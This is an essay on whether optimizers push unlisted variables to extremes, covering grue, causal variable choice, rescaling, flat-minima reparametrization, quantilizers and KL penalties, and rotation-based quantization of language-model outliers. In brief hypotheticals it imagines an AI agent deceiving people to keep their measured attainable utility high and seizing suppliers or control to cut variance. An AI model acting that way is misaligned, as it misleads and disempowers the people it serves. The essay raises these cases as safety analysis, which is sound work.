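Philosophers encountered the same problem in the study of induction, the inference from observed cases to new ones. Suppose people have observed a thousand green emeralds. As *Goodman's new riddle of induction* explains, all thousand are also grue, because "grue" applies to observed things that are green and unobserved things that are blue. People who extend the green pattern will expect the next emerald to be green, while people who extend the grue pattern will expect it to be blue.

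The definition of "grue" refers to observation only because we start with "green" and "blue". Suppose we also define "bleen" to mean blue and observed or green and unobserved. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as "grue if observed and bleen if not", and call it artificial for the same reason we might dismiss "grue".

Factorizations make this symmetry easy to see. If every emerald is green or blue, and observed or unobserved, there are four kinds of emerald. Garrabrant lists three non-trivial factorizations of a set of four elements, and here they are the three pairs of the variables "observed", "green" and "grue". Any two of these variables determine the third, and the set of four kinds gives us no reason to treat one of them as a mixture of the other two.

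Philosophers call predicates like "green" projectible because we can reasonably extend them to new cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, Goodman's paradox shows that learning by induction requires distinguishing projectible from non-projectible predicates. Goodman (1984) pointed out that a way of sorting things is neither true nor false, so the right way can't be the true one. Quine (1969) offered the intuitive answer that green emeralds form a kind because they resemble one another, but he considered the general notions of kind and similarity scientifically dubious.

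The philosopher David Miller used the weather to make a related point about counting. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. One forecast predicts cold, rainy and windy weather, and another predicts cold, dry and still weather. The first seems closer to the truth because it makes one mistake instead of three.

We can also call the weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Temperature and these two new variables describe the same eight kinds of weather as the original three.

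| | Hot? | Rainy? | Windy? | Minnesotan? | Arizonan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual weather | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| First forecast | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Second forecast | no | no | no | yes | yes |

If we count mistakes about "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan", the first forecast makes three and the second makes one. A safety rule telling an agent to change as few variables as possible would have the same problem. Cooling a hot, rainy and windy day changes one variable in the usual vocabulary and three in the other.

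Most people would still say that "rainy" is a better variable than "Minnesotan". The question is whether any reason for this preference would also support the corner-solution argument.

### What an agent can set separately

One option is to count each of the agent's controls as a variable. The room's controller can operate a heater and a window motor, but it has no device that changes the sum of heating power (h) and window opening (w) without changing their difference. Under this option, the variables are therefore h and w.

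If every combination of settings is feasible, though, the corner-solution argument fails for the reason given above. A controller that only has to save electricity will turn the heater off, but it could leave the window in any position. The argument can still work when controls share a supply, as the baker's two scoops share a sack of flour, because the trade-off condition can then hold.

Requiring only that the agent can change each variable a little while holding the others fixed might include such cases, but the condition would no longer select one list of variables. At an interior option, every continuous description meets it, including total flour and the difference between the two amounts. The amounts of bread and cake flour are distinctive because the baker has a scoop for each.

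People also don't usually worry about the controls themselves. An AI system that acts by writing messages controls only its words. A message that ruins someone can consist of ordinary words, and it is hard to say what would count as an extreme value for a message.

### What an intervention can change separately

In the study of causation, an intervention is an action from outside a system that sets some variables and leaves the others alone. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, asks what happens to interventions when the same system is described with different variables. He considers two particles with positions P₁ and P₂ along an axis and redescribes them with C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂.

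If the particles are at 2 and 3, then C = 7 and D = 8. Moving only the first particle, to 0, changes C to 3 and D to 6. Setting C to 4 while holding D at 8 moves both particles, to 0 and 4. A change to one variable in either description is therefore a change to two in the other. So whether an action changes only one variable depends on which other variables are on the list, which is also why holding checking time fixed had such different results from holding busy time fixed.

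Spirtes describes a physical reason to prefer the positions in this example. The particles occupy separate regions of space, so reliably changing C without D would require coordinating two distant changes at the same instant, which would take a faster-than-light signal. But he argues that this reason applies to few of the cases where people study causes. A country's GDP and inflation don't occupy separate regions, and neither do a person's IQ and personality. Laws and drugs can also change several things at once, and typically nobody knows in advance whether they act on a single variable.

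Researchers first measured total cholesterol, and later discovered that it mixes one kind, LDL, that causes heart attacks with another, HDL, that prevents them. Raising someone's total cholesterol is therefore an ambiguous intervention, and *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* concludes that the total is unsuitable as a cause in such studies. The philosopher James Woodward and others have adopted a constraint on variables because of problems like this. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* uses a similar criterion, that a good variable has the same causal effect however the lower-level details bring it about.

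By this standard, busy time is a bad variable for predicting utility in the computing example, because an extra half hour of it adds 0.5 to W if the system is drafting and 1 if it is checking. But busy time is a good variable for predicting when the computer will be free for someone else. "Checking" may also be a mixture, if looking for factual errors is worth more than looking for misspelled words. So whether a variable is good by this standard depends on the effect being predicted and the level of detail.

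Philosophers still disagree about whether causal considerations can do better. In *Green and grue causal variables*, Eberhardt (2016) takes Spirtes's example to suggest that there is no "correct" set of causal variables. He extends the result to linear structural equation models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus an error term, and examines how far interventions or a preference for simpler systems can help us choose variables. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2014) argues that an earlier version of Woodward's theory constrains variables too weakly to show why the abstract explanations of biology or economics are sometimes the best ones.

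According to *A model based approach to the problem of variable choice*, scientists should justify their variables by the limits of the measurements, data and modeling techniques available to them. This seems a realistic account of scientific practice. Applied to Russell's claim, it would mean that which variables go to extremes depends partly on the instruments we have.

Suppose we could settle on drafting and checking as the variables that interventions change separately. The corner-solution argument would then work in the computing example, but only because both activities need the same hour of computer time. If checking had its own computer, the interventions would still give us the same two variables, but an objective that includes only drafting would not constrain checking.

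### What varies independently

Statistical independence offers a different way to choose the variables. Judea Pearl's methods can often infer from data which variables cause which, but as Garrabrant points out, they assume that someone has already divided the world into variables. Garrabrant tries to infer the factorization as well, starting with only a set of states and their probabilities.

He calls two variables orthogonal if, roughly, they don't depend on any factor in common. His main theorem implies that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. The pattern of independence in data can therefore rule out some factorizations.

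The two railway switches have four possible joint states. Suppose the left switch makes its train turn with probability 0.2 and the right one with probability 0.3, independently of each other. We could also record whether the two switches are in different positions. They differ with probability 0.7 if the left train turns and 0.3 if it doesn't, so this new variable isn't independent of the left switch, and it isn't independent of the right switch either. Of the three non-trivial factorizations of the four states, only "left and right" has independent factors.

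If both probabilities are 0.5, however, any two of the three variables are independent, so we can't tell from the data which pair to use. The same problem arises with Spirtes's particles. He gives their positions independent normal distributions with equal variance. The variables C and D are then correlated, but the sum and difference of the positions are independent, just as the positions are.

Even when the data select a list of variables, they show how the world varied before the agent optimized it. Drafting and checking times may be independent in the records of a computer that sat idle most of the day. Once an agent fills the whole hour, every extra minute of drafting leaves one less for checking. The corner-solution argument depends on this competition for time, and independence in the old records doesn't show whether it exists. If the agent could reach every combination of the independent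 factors, it would again have no reason to push the omitted ones in any direction.

### What people's preferences range over

Russell worries that people may hate the result, so perhaps the list should contain whatever people care about. Additive conjoint measurement, a theory from mathematical psychology, shows how much structure we can recover from preferences. Suppose people rank jobs by salary and commute, and their preference between two salaries never depends on the commute. Under some further conditions, there are functions f and g such that people always prefer the job with the higher f(salary) + g(commute). These functions are unique except for their zero points and a shared unit.

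The theory supplies scales for salary and commute only after someone has specified that a job consists of a salary and a commute. Preferences alone may not determine which variables to use. The baker's regulars, who want 3 kg of each product, score a plan by −(x − 3)² − (y − 3)², the sum of a term for bread and a term for cake. The same score equals −(t − 6)²/2 − d²/2, the sum of a term for the total flour t and a term for the difference d. The regulars' preferences therefore fit either pair of variables.

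In consumer theory, the economist Kelvin Lancaster distinguished goods from the characteristics people want in them, such as the nutrients in food. A choice can be extreme in terms of one but not the other. Suppose a canteen has to order ten portions from four dishes.

| Dish | Protein per portion | Carbohydrate per portion |
|---|---|---|
| Steak | 30 g | 0 g |
| Rice | 0 g | 30 g |
| Clear soup | 0 g | 0 g |
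| Stew | 10 g | 10 g |

If the canteen wants 100 g of each nutrient, ten portions of stew are an optimal order. In terms of dishes, this order is a vertex, with stew at its maximum and everything else at zero. In terms of nutrients, it is the point (100, 100), well inside a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (300, 0) and (0, 300). A vertex can map to an interior point here because the map from dishes to nutrients isn't one-to-one. For example, if the canteen can order fractions of a portion, equal amounts of steak, rice and soup provide the same nutrients as the stew.

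For a canteen that orders only to maximize protein, the argument works in both lists. The best order is ten steaks, which leaves carbohydrate at zero. If each steak came with 15 g of carbohydrate in its sauce, ten steaks would still be the best order, but carbohydrate would be at 150 g, the middle of its range. People's interest in carbohydrate is a reason to list it, but the amount in the best order depends on the menu.

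### What people are able to achieve

Some work on AI side effects tracks people's ability to get what they want instead of features of the world, because the size of a physical change is a poor guide to how much it matters. Jumbling stars that nobody could ever reach would change the world state enormously but make no difference to us. An unexpected $20,000 bonus matters a lot to most people, and it would matter just as much to someone who had no idea what money, or anything else, is made of.

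We can define a person's attainable utility, for a given goal and starting state, as the highest expected utility they could reach from that state. It doesn't depend on how we label states, provided that we relabel the available actions and their consequences to match. Suppose the computer's owner wants to use it for half of the same hour. The owner can do this if the agent leaves half an hour free but not if it fills the hour, whether we record checking time, busy time or electricity.

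This approach still requires us to decide whose goals count and how to compare losses on different goals. It also matters whether we measure what people can achieve or what they believe they can achieve, because an agent could keep the second measure high by deceiving them.

The corner-solution argument has no direct counterpart here, since there is no list of n variables from which an objective could omit some. We can still ask whether an agent gains by reducing what others can achieve. In the computing example it does, because the agent can't draft while the owner is using the computer.

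## What makes a value extreme once the variable is chosen?

After choosing a variable, such as the diameter of the smiling faces in Soares's example, we still have to decide which values count as extreme. The word has at least four senses. A value can be at an end of the variable's range, far from the variable's present value, in the tail of a probability distribution, or where the probability density is low. To see how much each sense depends on the scale, we can rescale the variable without mixing in any others, for instance by using the logarithm of the diameter.

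*Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, a post on the Alignment Forum, separates two of these senses when it discusses how to tell that optimization has gone too far. One warning sign is a score that is extreme compared with most of the space of options, and another is an input that is unboundedly large or small. One sign can appear without the other. For example, the baker whose regulars want 3 kg of each product gets the best score in the whole triangle with two moderate amounts of flour.

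### Rescaling a single variable

A value at an end of a variable's range stays at an end under any strictly monotone rescaling. For example, the smallest face anyone can build also has the smallest log size.

Distance from the present value is less robust to rescaling. Suppose the faces are now 1 cm across. Shrinking them to 1 nanometer changes the diameter by slightly less than 1 cm, while enlarging them to 3 cm changes it by 2 cm. On a log scale, though, the shrinking covers seven orders of magnitude and the enlargement less than half of one. If two values are on the same side of the present one, the farther one stays farther under every monotone rescaling, because the nearer value stays in between. If they are on opposite sides, stretching one side can change which is farther.

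A value's quantile, the probability of drawing that value or a lower one, is a better measure of extremeness because strictly increasing transformations preserve it. If h is strictly increasing, then h(X) is at most h(a) exactly when X is at most a, so the two events have the same probability. If h is strictly decreasing, the tails swap, and a value above 99% of draws becomes a value below 99% of them.

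Probability density depends on the scale because it is probability per unit of that scale. If u = h(x), the density at u is the density at x divided by |h′(x)|, so a rescaling that stretches some regions more than others can change which values have high density. For example, let X be lognormal with μ = 0 and σ = 1, so ln X has a standard normal distribution.

| Value of X | Share of draws below it | Density per unit of X | Density per unit of ln X |
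|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14% | 0.090 | 0.0045 |
| 0.37 | 16% | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 98% | 0.006 | 0.046 |

Density is highest at 0.37 on the original scale and at 1 on the log scale, while the median is 1 on both. The value 0.05 is about 16 times as dense as 8 on the original scale, but 8 is about ten times as dense as 0.05 on the log scale.

If we replace each value with its quantile, we remove the differences in density. The new variable is uniform between 0 and 1, so no value is in a low-density region.

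Counting standard deviations from the mean still gives a result that depends on the scale. The value 0.05 is 0.7 standard deviations below the mean on the original scale and 3.0 below it on the log scale. No low value can look extreme by this test on the original scale, because zero is only about 0.8 standard deviations below the mean.

| Sense of "extreme" | What it requires besides the variable | Does it survive a strictly monotone rescaling? |
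|---|---|---|
| End of the range | a feasible set | yes, though the ends may swap |
| Far from the present value | a distance | no |
| In the tail | a distribution | yes, though the tails may swap |
| Low density | a distribution and a scale | no |

The tail sense still requires someone to supply the distribution. *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* raises a version of this problem for a measure of optimization that Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2008. The measure takes the share of all states that are at least as good as the one an optimizer reaches, and expresses it in bits, the number of times one would have to halve the set of states to get down to that share. The post objects that any such ranking depends on the number of states. With the two railway switches, reaching the best of four outcomes takes two bits of optimization. But if the log splits that outcome into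 ten arrival times, ten of the 13 states are at least as good as the one reached, and the same result takes only 0.4 bits.

### Temperatures and odds

Some familiar changes of scale are monotone only in pieces, and these can move an end of the range to the middle. Physicists describe how hot something is by either the thermodynamic temperature T or the inverse temperature β, which is 1/T in suitable units. For ordinary matter T is positive, so β falls as T rises, and the ends swap. But the nuclear spins in a crystal can have a negative temperature, and physicists have prepared such states since the 1950s.

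If each spin has energy 0 or 1, the share of spins in the high-energy state is 1/(1 + e^β), which is above one half when β is negative.

| Temperature T | Inverse temperature β | Share of spins with high energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 27% |
| +∞ or −∞ | 0 | 50% |
| −1 | −1 | 73% |
| −0.2 | −5 | 99.3% |

Both ends of the temperature scale correspond to an even split of the spins, so someone who knew only the temperature might call that state infinitely extreme, even though it is in the middle of the range of β and of the energy. The states with the least and the most energy are on either side of T = 0. The rule about monotone rescalings doesn't apply here because 1/T decreases on each half of the temperature scale but jumps at zero.

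Converting a probability p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), preserves the order of values but changes which steps look large. Raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.99 adds 0.49, and raising it from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds only 0.0099, but each step adds about 4.6 in log-odds. Similarly, if the agent that fills the cauldron builds helpers to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, it gains less than a tenth of a percentage point but cuts the risk of failure tenfold.

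Like softmax parameters, log-odds have no ends, so certainty isn't on the new scale at all.

### Flat minima and the missing metric

Neural network researchers have argued about a problem of this kind for years. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors on the training examples. A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. According to an old hypothesis, networks at flat minima generalize better, meaning they make fewer errors on new examples.

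Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that the usual measures of flatness depend on how we describe the network. For instance, a tiny network might multiply its input by a weight θ₁, replace the result with zero if it is negative, and multiply by a second weight θ₂. If the only training example has input 1 and correct output 1, the squared error for positive weights is (θ₁θ₂ − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have zero loss and give the same output for every input.

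One common measure of sharpness adds up the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. At a minimum of this network, the sum is 2θ₁² + 2θ₂², which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). Dinh and colleagues prove that, in networks of this type, any minimum with some curvature has equivalents that are arbitrarily sharp. Another measure of flatness is the volume of the connected region where the loss stays nearly constant. Dinh and colleagues show that this volume is infinite at every minimum where neither layer's weights are all zero, so it can't separate good minima from bad ones.

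A change of variables for the weights can make one minimum the flattest or the sharpest of the group by stretching the scale around it more or less than around the others. The model's predictions at each minimum stay the same.

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, reply that researchers have left the metric out of the calculation. Sharpness describes how fast the loss rises per unit of distance, so it depends on a metric. In the usual coordinates the metric is the identity matrix, so people drop it from the formulas and then forget to transform it when they change coordinates.

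If a model has one weight, θ, and its loss is θ², the second derivative of the loss is 2. If we record the weight as ψ = 3θ instead, the loss is ψ²/9 and the second derivative is 2/9, so the minimum looks nine times flatter. But a step of length 1 in ψ is a step of length 1/3 in θ, so its squared length measured in θ is 1/9. Dividing the second derivative by the squared length of a unit step, measured in θ, gives 2 for both variables.

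When there are many weights, let H be the matrix of second derivatives at a minimum, G the metric, and J the matrix of derivatives of the new variables with respect to the old ones. Changing variables turns H into J⁻ᵀHJ⁻¹ and G into J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹. G⁻¹H therefore becomes J(G⁻¹H)J⁻¹, which has the same trace, determinant and eigenvalues as G⁻¹H.

The same fix works for densities. Kristiadi and colleagues divide a density by the square root of the metric's determinant, which gives probability per unit of volume under that metric. Suppose we choose ordinary distance in X as the metric for the lognormal variable. On the log scale, u = ln X, a small step du has length e^u du, so we divide the density at u by e^u. The result peaks at u = −1, which is X = 0.37 again. If we instead choose a metric in which doubling X always covers the same distance, the peak is at X = 1 on both scales.

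Once we state the metric, everyone can agree on the densest value whatever scale they use, but the calculation doesn't determine which metric to state. Kristiadi and colleagues emphasize that any metric gives invariance if we transform it correctly, and that invariance is therefore a poor reason to prefer the popular Fisher metric, which measures how much a change in the network's weights changes its predicted probabilities.

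### Choosing a metric

Stating a metric also doesn't settle the comparison between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), because these are two different points, not two labels for one point. If we measure distance in the original weights, the sharpness is 4 at (1, 1) and 200 at (10, 0.1) in every parameterization. Kristiadi and colleagues set aside symmetries that relate different points in this way. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) catalogs them for a simple class of networks, where they include reordering the hidden units and rescaling each one separately. It concludes that some of the degeneracy of the loss surface comes from the representation and not from the predictor.

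One solution is to measure sharpness with a metric that depends only on the network's predictions. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) defines sharpness as the trace of G⁻¹H, where G is the Fisher metric, and proves that it is the same for parameter settings related by a smooth map that preserves the network's function. The theory assumes that G is positive definite near each minimum, which is false in the tiny network. Moving along the curve θ₁θ₂ = 1 changes no predictions, so the movement has length zero under G, and G has no inverse. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that this happens in overparameterized networks generally.

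Programmers usually avoid this problem by adding a small constant λ to the diagonal of G. If the tiny network's predictions have noise with variance 1 and λ is 1, the sharpness is 1.33 at (1, 1) and 1.98 at (10, 0.1). These values are much closer together than 4 and 200, but they still differ, so the sharpness isn't invariant. Ahmed and colleagues also add such a constant, and keep only the diagonal of G in their experiments. They acknowledge that their estimate is only approximately invariant.

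The choice of metric can determine whether we should prefer a flat minimum or a sharp one. *Flatness After All?* (Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron, 2025) gives two examples. If we want to estimate the best weights, we naturally measure error as the distance between our weights and the best ones. Under certain conditions, the expected squared error is proportional to the trace of the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, so a sharper minimum is better, just as the lowest point of a narrow valley is easier to locate. If we want good predictions, we should instead measure distances between the losses that different weights produce, which leads to a different conclusion.

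For predictions, Shoham and colleagues recommend the trace of H(H + λI)⁻¹, where λ is now the strength of weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. The trace roughly counts the directions in which the loss curves much more than the penalty does. They also note that weight decay breaks the equivalence that Dinh and colleagues relied on. The sum of squared weights is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), so training with the penalty would favor the first setting. The metric is then based partly on the training procedure rather than chosen freely.

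In *On the Curvature of the Loss Landscape*, Pouplin, Roy and colleagues (2023) argue instead that we should measure flatness separately in each parameter space, and that their own measure, scalar curvature, should not be invariant when the parameters change. This position is coherent, but it makes generalization harder to explain by flatness, because a network makes the same errors on new examples whichever parameters we use to describe it.

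A measure can be independent of labels and still not track anything useful. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained image classifiers with and without common regularization methods, such as weight decay and data augmentation. They used two measures of sharpness that stay the same when whole layers are rescaled. The regularized networks typically reached sharper minima than the unregularized ones, yet often generalized better.

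Russell's sentence about extreme values gives no metric or reference distribution. It needs neither if "extreme" means at the end of the range. But the claim is incomplete without a metric if "extreme" means far from how things are now, and without a reference distribution if it means unlike how things usually are.

### Limiting an optimizer without listing variables

Some proposals for safer optimizers do state a reference distribution. The researcher Jessica Taylor developed the quantilizer, which starts with a base distribution over plans and ranks the plans by score. Instead of taking the best plan, it draws at random from the top fraction q, so a 10% quantilizer draws from the best tenth of what the base distribution would produce.

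A q-quantilizer makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If harm is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm under the base distribution. For example, if one in 10,000 plans drawn from the base distribution is a disaster, a 1% quantilizer picks a disaster with probability at most 1%, however high the disasters score.

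A second method penalizes departures from a reference policy. If the reference policy gives plan a the probability π₀(a) and the new policy gives it π(a), the usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) over all plans. Maximizing the expected score minus β times this divergence gives a policy in which π(a) is proportional to π₀(a)e^(score/β).

Neither method depends on how we label the plans. A relabeled plan keeps its score and its probability, so it keeps its place in the ranking and its ratio π(a)/π₀(a). If the plans form a continuum, a change of variables multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. Dinh and colleagues likewise observe that the divergence is invariant to a change of parameters, while flatness is not.

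An entropy bonus on a continuous quantity depends on the scale we choose, because the highest-entropy distribution on a bounded range is uniform on that scale. For faces between 1 nanometer and 1 centimeter across, a uniform distribution over diameters makes 90% of them larger than a millimeter, while a uniform distribution over log diameters makes only 14% that large.

Both methods depend on the base distribution, the strength of the limit, and the score. An example with three plans shows that they use the score differently.

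| Plan | Base probability | Score | Probability under a 10% quantilizer | Probability under a divergence penalty with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 1 | 0% | 84% |
| Clever | 9% | 2 | 90% | 10% |
| Strange | 1% | 10 | 10% | 6% |

If the strange plan's score rises from 10 to 100, perhaps through an error, the ranking of the plans stays the same, and so do the quantilizer's choices. Under the divergence penalty, however, the strange plan's probability rises above 99.9999%. The penalty's effect therefore depends on the scale of the score, although it does not depend on how the plans are labeled.

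*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a post that defends quantilizers, argues that the base distribution should imitate human behavior, or at least be a distribution over policies whose outcomes people can evaluate. The threshold should depend on how reliable the score is, as measured by a bound on its average error over ordinary policies. The post concedes that an agent could then optimize strongly only if its scores were very accurate. One reader commented that almost any way of restraining a policy, including the divergence penalty, is optimal under some assumption about how the score might be wrong. The useful question is therefore which assumption fits the problems people face.

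A uniform distribution over plans would be a bad base because a plan's weight would again depend on how plans are counted. Splitting one plan into ten near-copies would give it ten times the weight, as happened with arrival times in the railway log. With a base of human plans, the ten copies share the original's probability.

The result also depends on whether the agent quantilizes whole plans or individual steps. A 10% quantilizer over whole plans can make a plan at most ten times as likely as under the base distribution. If a plan has ten steps and the agent quantilizes each one separately at 10%, the plan can become up to ten billion times as likely. The post proposes sampling the steps one by one from a single distribution over whole plans, which would keep the limit at ten times.

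### When the target is an ordinary number

An objective can also ask for a perfectly ordinary value, such as 15 widgets. We saw that this should give an AI less reason to take over the widget industry than a goal of making as many as possible. But suppose output varies at random, and the score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. Then the expected score splits into two parts:

E[−(v − 15)²] = −(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)².

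The agent can remove the second part by making the average exactly 15. The expected score is then −4 if the standard deviation is 2, and −0.01 if it is 0.1, so the agent has a reason to build spare capacity, control its suppliers and remove anything that might interfere. The worry is that it would push the variance unusually low, and that a powerful agent might take control of a great deal to do so.

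This argument has changed the variable. The output v is at 15, somewhere in the middle of its range, while the deviation |v − 15| is at its minimum of zero. We can do this for any target, since every point is at the minimum distance from itself. The deviation also isn't a relabeling of v, because 14 and 16 widgets both have a deviation of 1. So a deviation at the end of its range is not by itself evidence of danger.

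Zero variance keeps its meaning under rescaling, because a quantity that is certain stays certain on every scale. A lottery with zero variance is a corner of the set of lotteries, like the room that is certain to be at 21 degrees. Whether a nonzero variance counts as small, however, can depend on the scale. An output equally likely to be 1 or 3 has half the standard deviation of one equally likely to be 10 or 14, but more than three times as much on a log scale.

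The effect on safety depends on what the agent has to change to reduce the variance. In the heated room, the controller could reach exactly 21 degrees with the window shut or half open, and the objective didn't favor either. Suppose gusts of wind through the window add random variation with a standard deviation of 2w degrees, where w is how far the window is open. The expected score at an average of 21 degrees is then −4w², so the agent shuts the window completely. The noise has broken the tie and moved a variable that the objective doesn't mention to the end of its range. But if the temperature were steadiest with the window half open, the agent would leave it half open under the same objective. This is the trade-off condition again, with low variance as the quantity the agent maximizes.

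Even a small penalty on effort can stop the process. Suppose c units of spare capacity reduce the variance of the widget output from 4 to 4/(1 + c). With no penalty, more capacity is always better. If the objective deducts 0.01 points per unit, the best choice is 19 units, which leaves a standard deviation of about 0.45. The argument therefore holds for an agent that can always gain a little more certainty by using something its objective doesn't count, but not for precise targets in general. Such agents aren't hard to imagine.

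Some people make the broader claim that hitting any target precisely enough requires pushing some other parameter to an extreme. One example is an AI that must keep the oxygen in the air at exactly 21.45600%. But most of the difficulty in this example comes from the size of the change, not the number of decimal places. Dry air is about 20.95% oxygen, and reaching the target by adding oxygen would take more than 30 trillion tonnes of it.

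The claim also assumes that a perfectly optimized outcome is like a random draw from all the ways the Earth could be, most of which people couldn't survive. A random draw requires a measure over those possibilities, and the argument doesn't specify one. Finding some parameter with an unusual value isn't enough either, because among 100 independent quantities, there is an 87% chance that at least one is in the top or bottom 1% of its own distribution, even without an optimizer.

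A dumpling that weighs exactly 1 kg is a more modest target. If a cook makes many dumplings of about that size, the one closest to 1 kg will probably be unremarkable in every other way. Each further decimal place takes about ten times as many dumplings by this method, so an agent that knew no other method would push its use of dough to an extreme. But a cook with a good scale and a pinch of flour can get the next decimal place with almost no extra resources.

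## What do outliers inside language models show?

Engineers who shrink language models to run on cheaper hardware have found a practical use for the fact that whether a value is extreme depends on the coordinates. A few of the numbers inside these models are thousands of times larger than the rest. Rotating the coordinates can remove most of these outliers without changing the function the model computes.

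### One large number among thousands

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. In Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2 7B, the list has 4,096 numbers. Each block of the model computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. Researchers call the list the residual stream, each position in it a channel, and the number in a channel an activation. Activations change with every text, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training.

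In theory, no channel should be special. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that every part of the model reads from the stream and writes to it through matrices, so we could mix the channels in any invertible way and adjust the matrices to compensate. If training picked the coordinates arbitrarily, a large feature would be spread thinly over all the channels. But in a model with 1,280 channels, they found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 in which some activation was larger than 6, a threshold that picks out the extreme tail.

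Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, describe far larger outliers called massive activations, which occur in a few channels at a handful of tokens. In Llama 2 7B, an early block writes them into the residual stream, and a late block cancels them by adding values of the opposite sign. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that they are 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size and occur in fixed places, such as channels 138, 378 and 447 of GPT-2.

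Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a list of numbers are. We subtract the mean from each number, then divide the average fourth power of the results by the square of their average square. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A random direction in a space with many dimensions has coordinates that look like draws from a Gaussian, so Elhage and colleagues expect a kurtosis of about 3 if the channels are arbitrary. A higher value is evidence that they aren't. (A value of 3 doesn't prove that they are, since the features themselves could be Gaussian.)

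A list of 4,096 numbers in which one is 1,000 and the rest are zero has a kurtosis of about 4,094, the highest possible for a list of that length.

Such a list is hard to store in few bits. Quantization replaces each number with the nearest point on a coarse grid, which saves memory and speeds up the arithmetic. A common 4-bit grid has seven steps on each side of zero, and the largest number in the list sets the step size. If the largest number is 1,000, each step is about 143, and every number between −71 and 71 becomes zero. If the other activations are around 1 instead of exactly zero, they all become zero too.

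A Hadamard rotation spreads the large number across the whole list. Each new number is a sum of all the old ones with plus or minus signs, divided by the square root of how many there are. With 4,096 numbers, the divisor is 64, so every new entry is 1,000/64 ≈ 15.6 or −15.6. The length of the list, meaning the square root of the sum of its squares, is still √(4,096 × 15.625²) = 1,000. The same kind of rotation gave the best point of a 100-dimensional ball the value 0.1 in every variable.

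### Rotating the model to match

Rotating the activations alone would ruin the model, so engineers also change the weights that act on them. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and H is the rotation, *CentriQ* (2026) gives the identity Wx = (WHᵀ)(Hx), which holds because the transpose Hᵀ undoes H.

With two channels, H turns (x₁, x₂) into ((x₁ + x₂)/√2, (x₁ − x₂)/√2). If the input is (10, 0) and the weights are (3, 5), the output is 3 × 10 + 5 × 0 = 30. Rotating both gives an input of about (7.07, 7.07) and weights of about (5.66, −1.41), and the output is still 40 − 10 = 30.

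Engineers rotate the whole residual stream by first rotating the lists that enter the first block. They then change every matrix that reads from the stream to undo the rotation, and every matrix that writes to the stream to apply it. Before each block reads the stream, a normalization step divides the list by its length and multiplies it by a constant. A rotation doesn't change the length, so rotating before or after normalization gives the same result. Many models also rescale each channel separately at this point, and engineers have to move those scales into the next matrix before rotating the stream.

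Elhage and colleagues checked this on a real model by rotating all its matrices at random. The loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, changed by less than it does when training starts from a different random seed.

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) used such rotations to run LLaMA-2 70B with 4-bit weights and activations, and kept 99% of the model's accuracy on a set of standard tasks. *SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measured how rotation affects kurtosis in LLaMA-2 7B. The activations that blocks read from the residual stream had a kurtosis above 200 in many layers before rotation, and about 3 in all of them after a random rotation.

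The choice of rotation also matters. Liu and colleagues tried 100 random rotations of LLaMA-2 7B, and after 4-bit rounding the best scored 13 points higher than the worst in average accuracy. Before rounding, all 100 models compute the same function. Liu and colleagues therefore train the rotation itself to keep the rounded model's loss low.

### Tokens that rotation doesn't help

Rotating a list of numbers doesn't change its length, which is the square root of the sum of the squares. If a list of 4,096 numbers has length 1,000, the average of its squares is 1,000²/4,096, or about 244, so at least one entry has size 15.6 or more however the list is rotated. This is a problem for massive activations.

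Suppose normalization gives every token's list a length of 64, so that the average squared value is 1. One channel holds a fixed share of the squared length, and the values in the other channels look Gaussian. The table gives rough values for the squared error from 4-bit rounding, as a share of the squared length.

| Share held by one channel | No rotation | Random rotation | Hadamard rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
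| 50% | 50% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| 99% | 1% | 2.5% | 0.3% |

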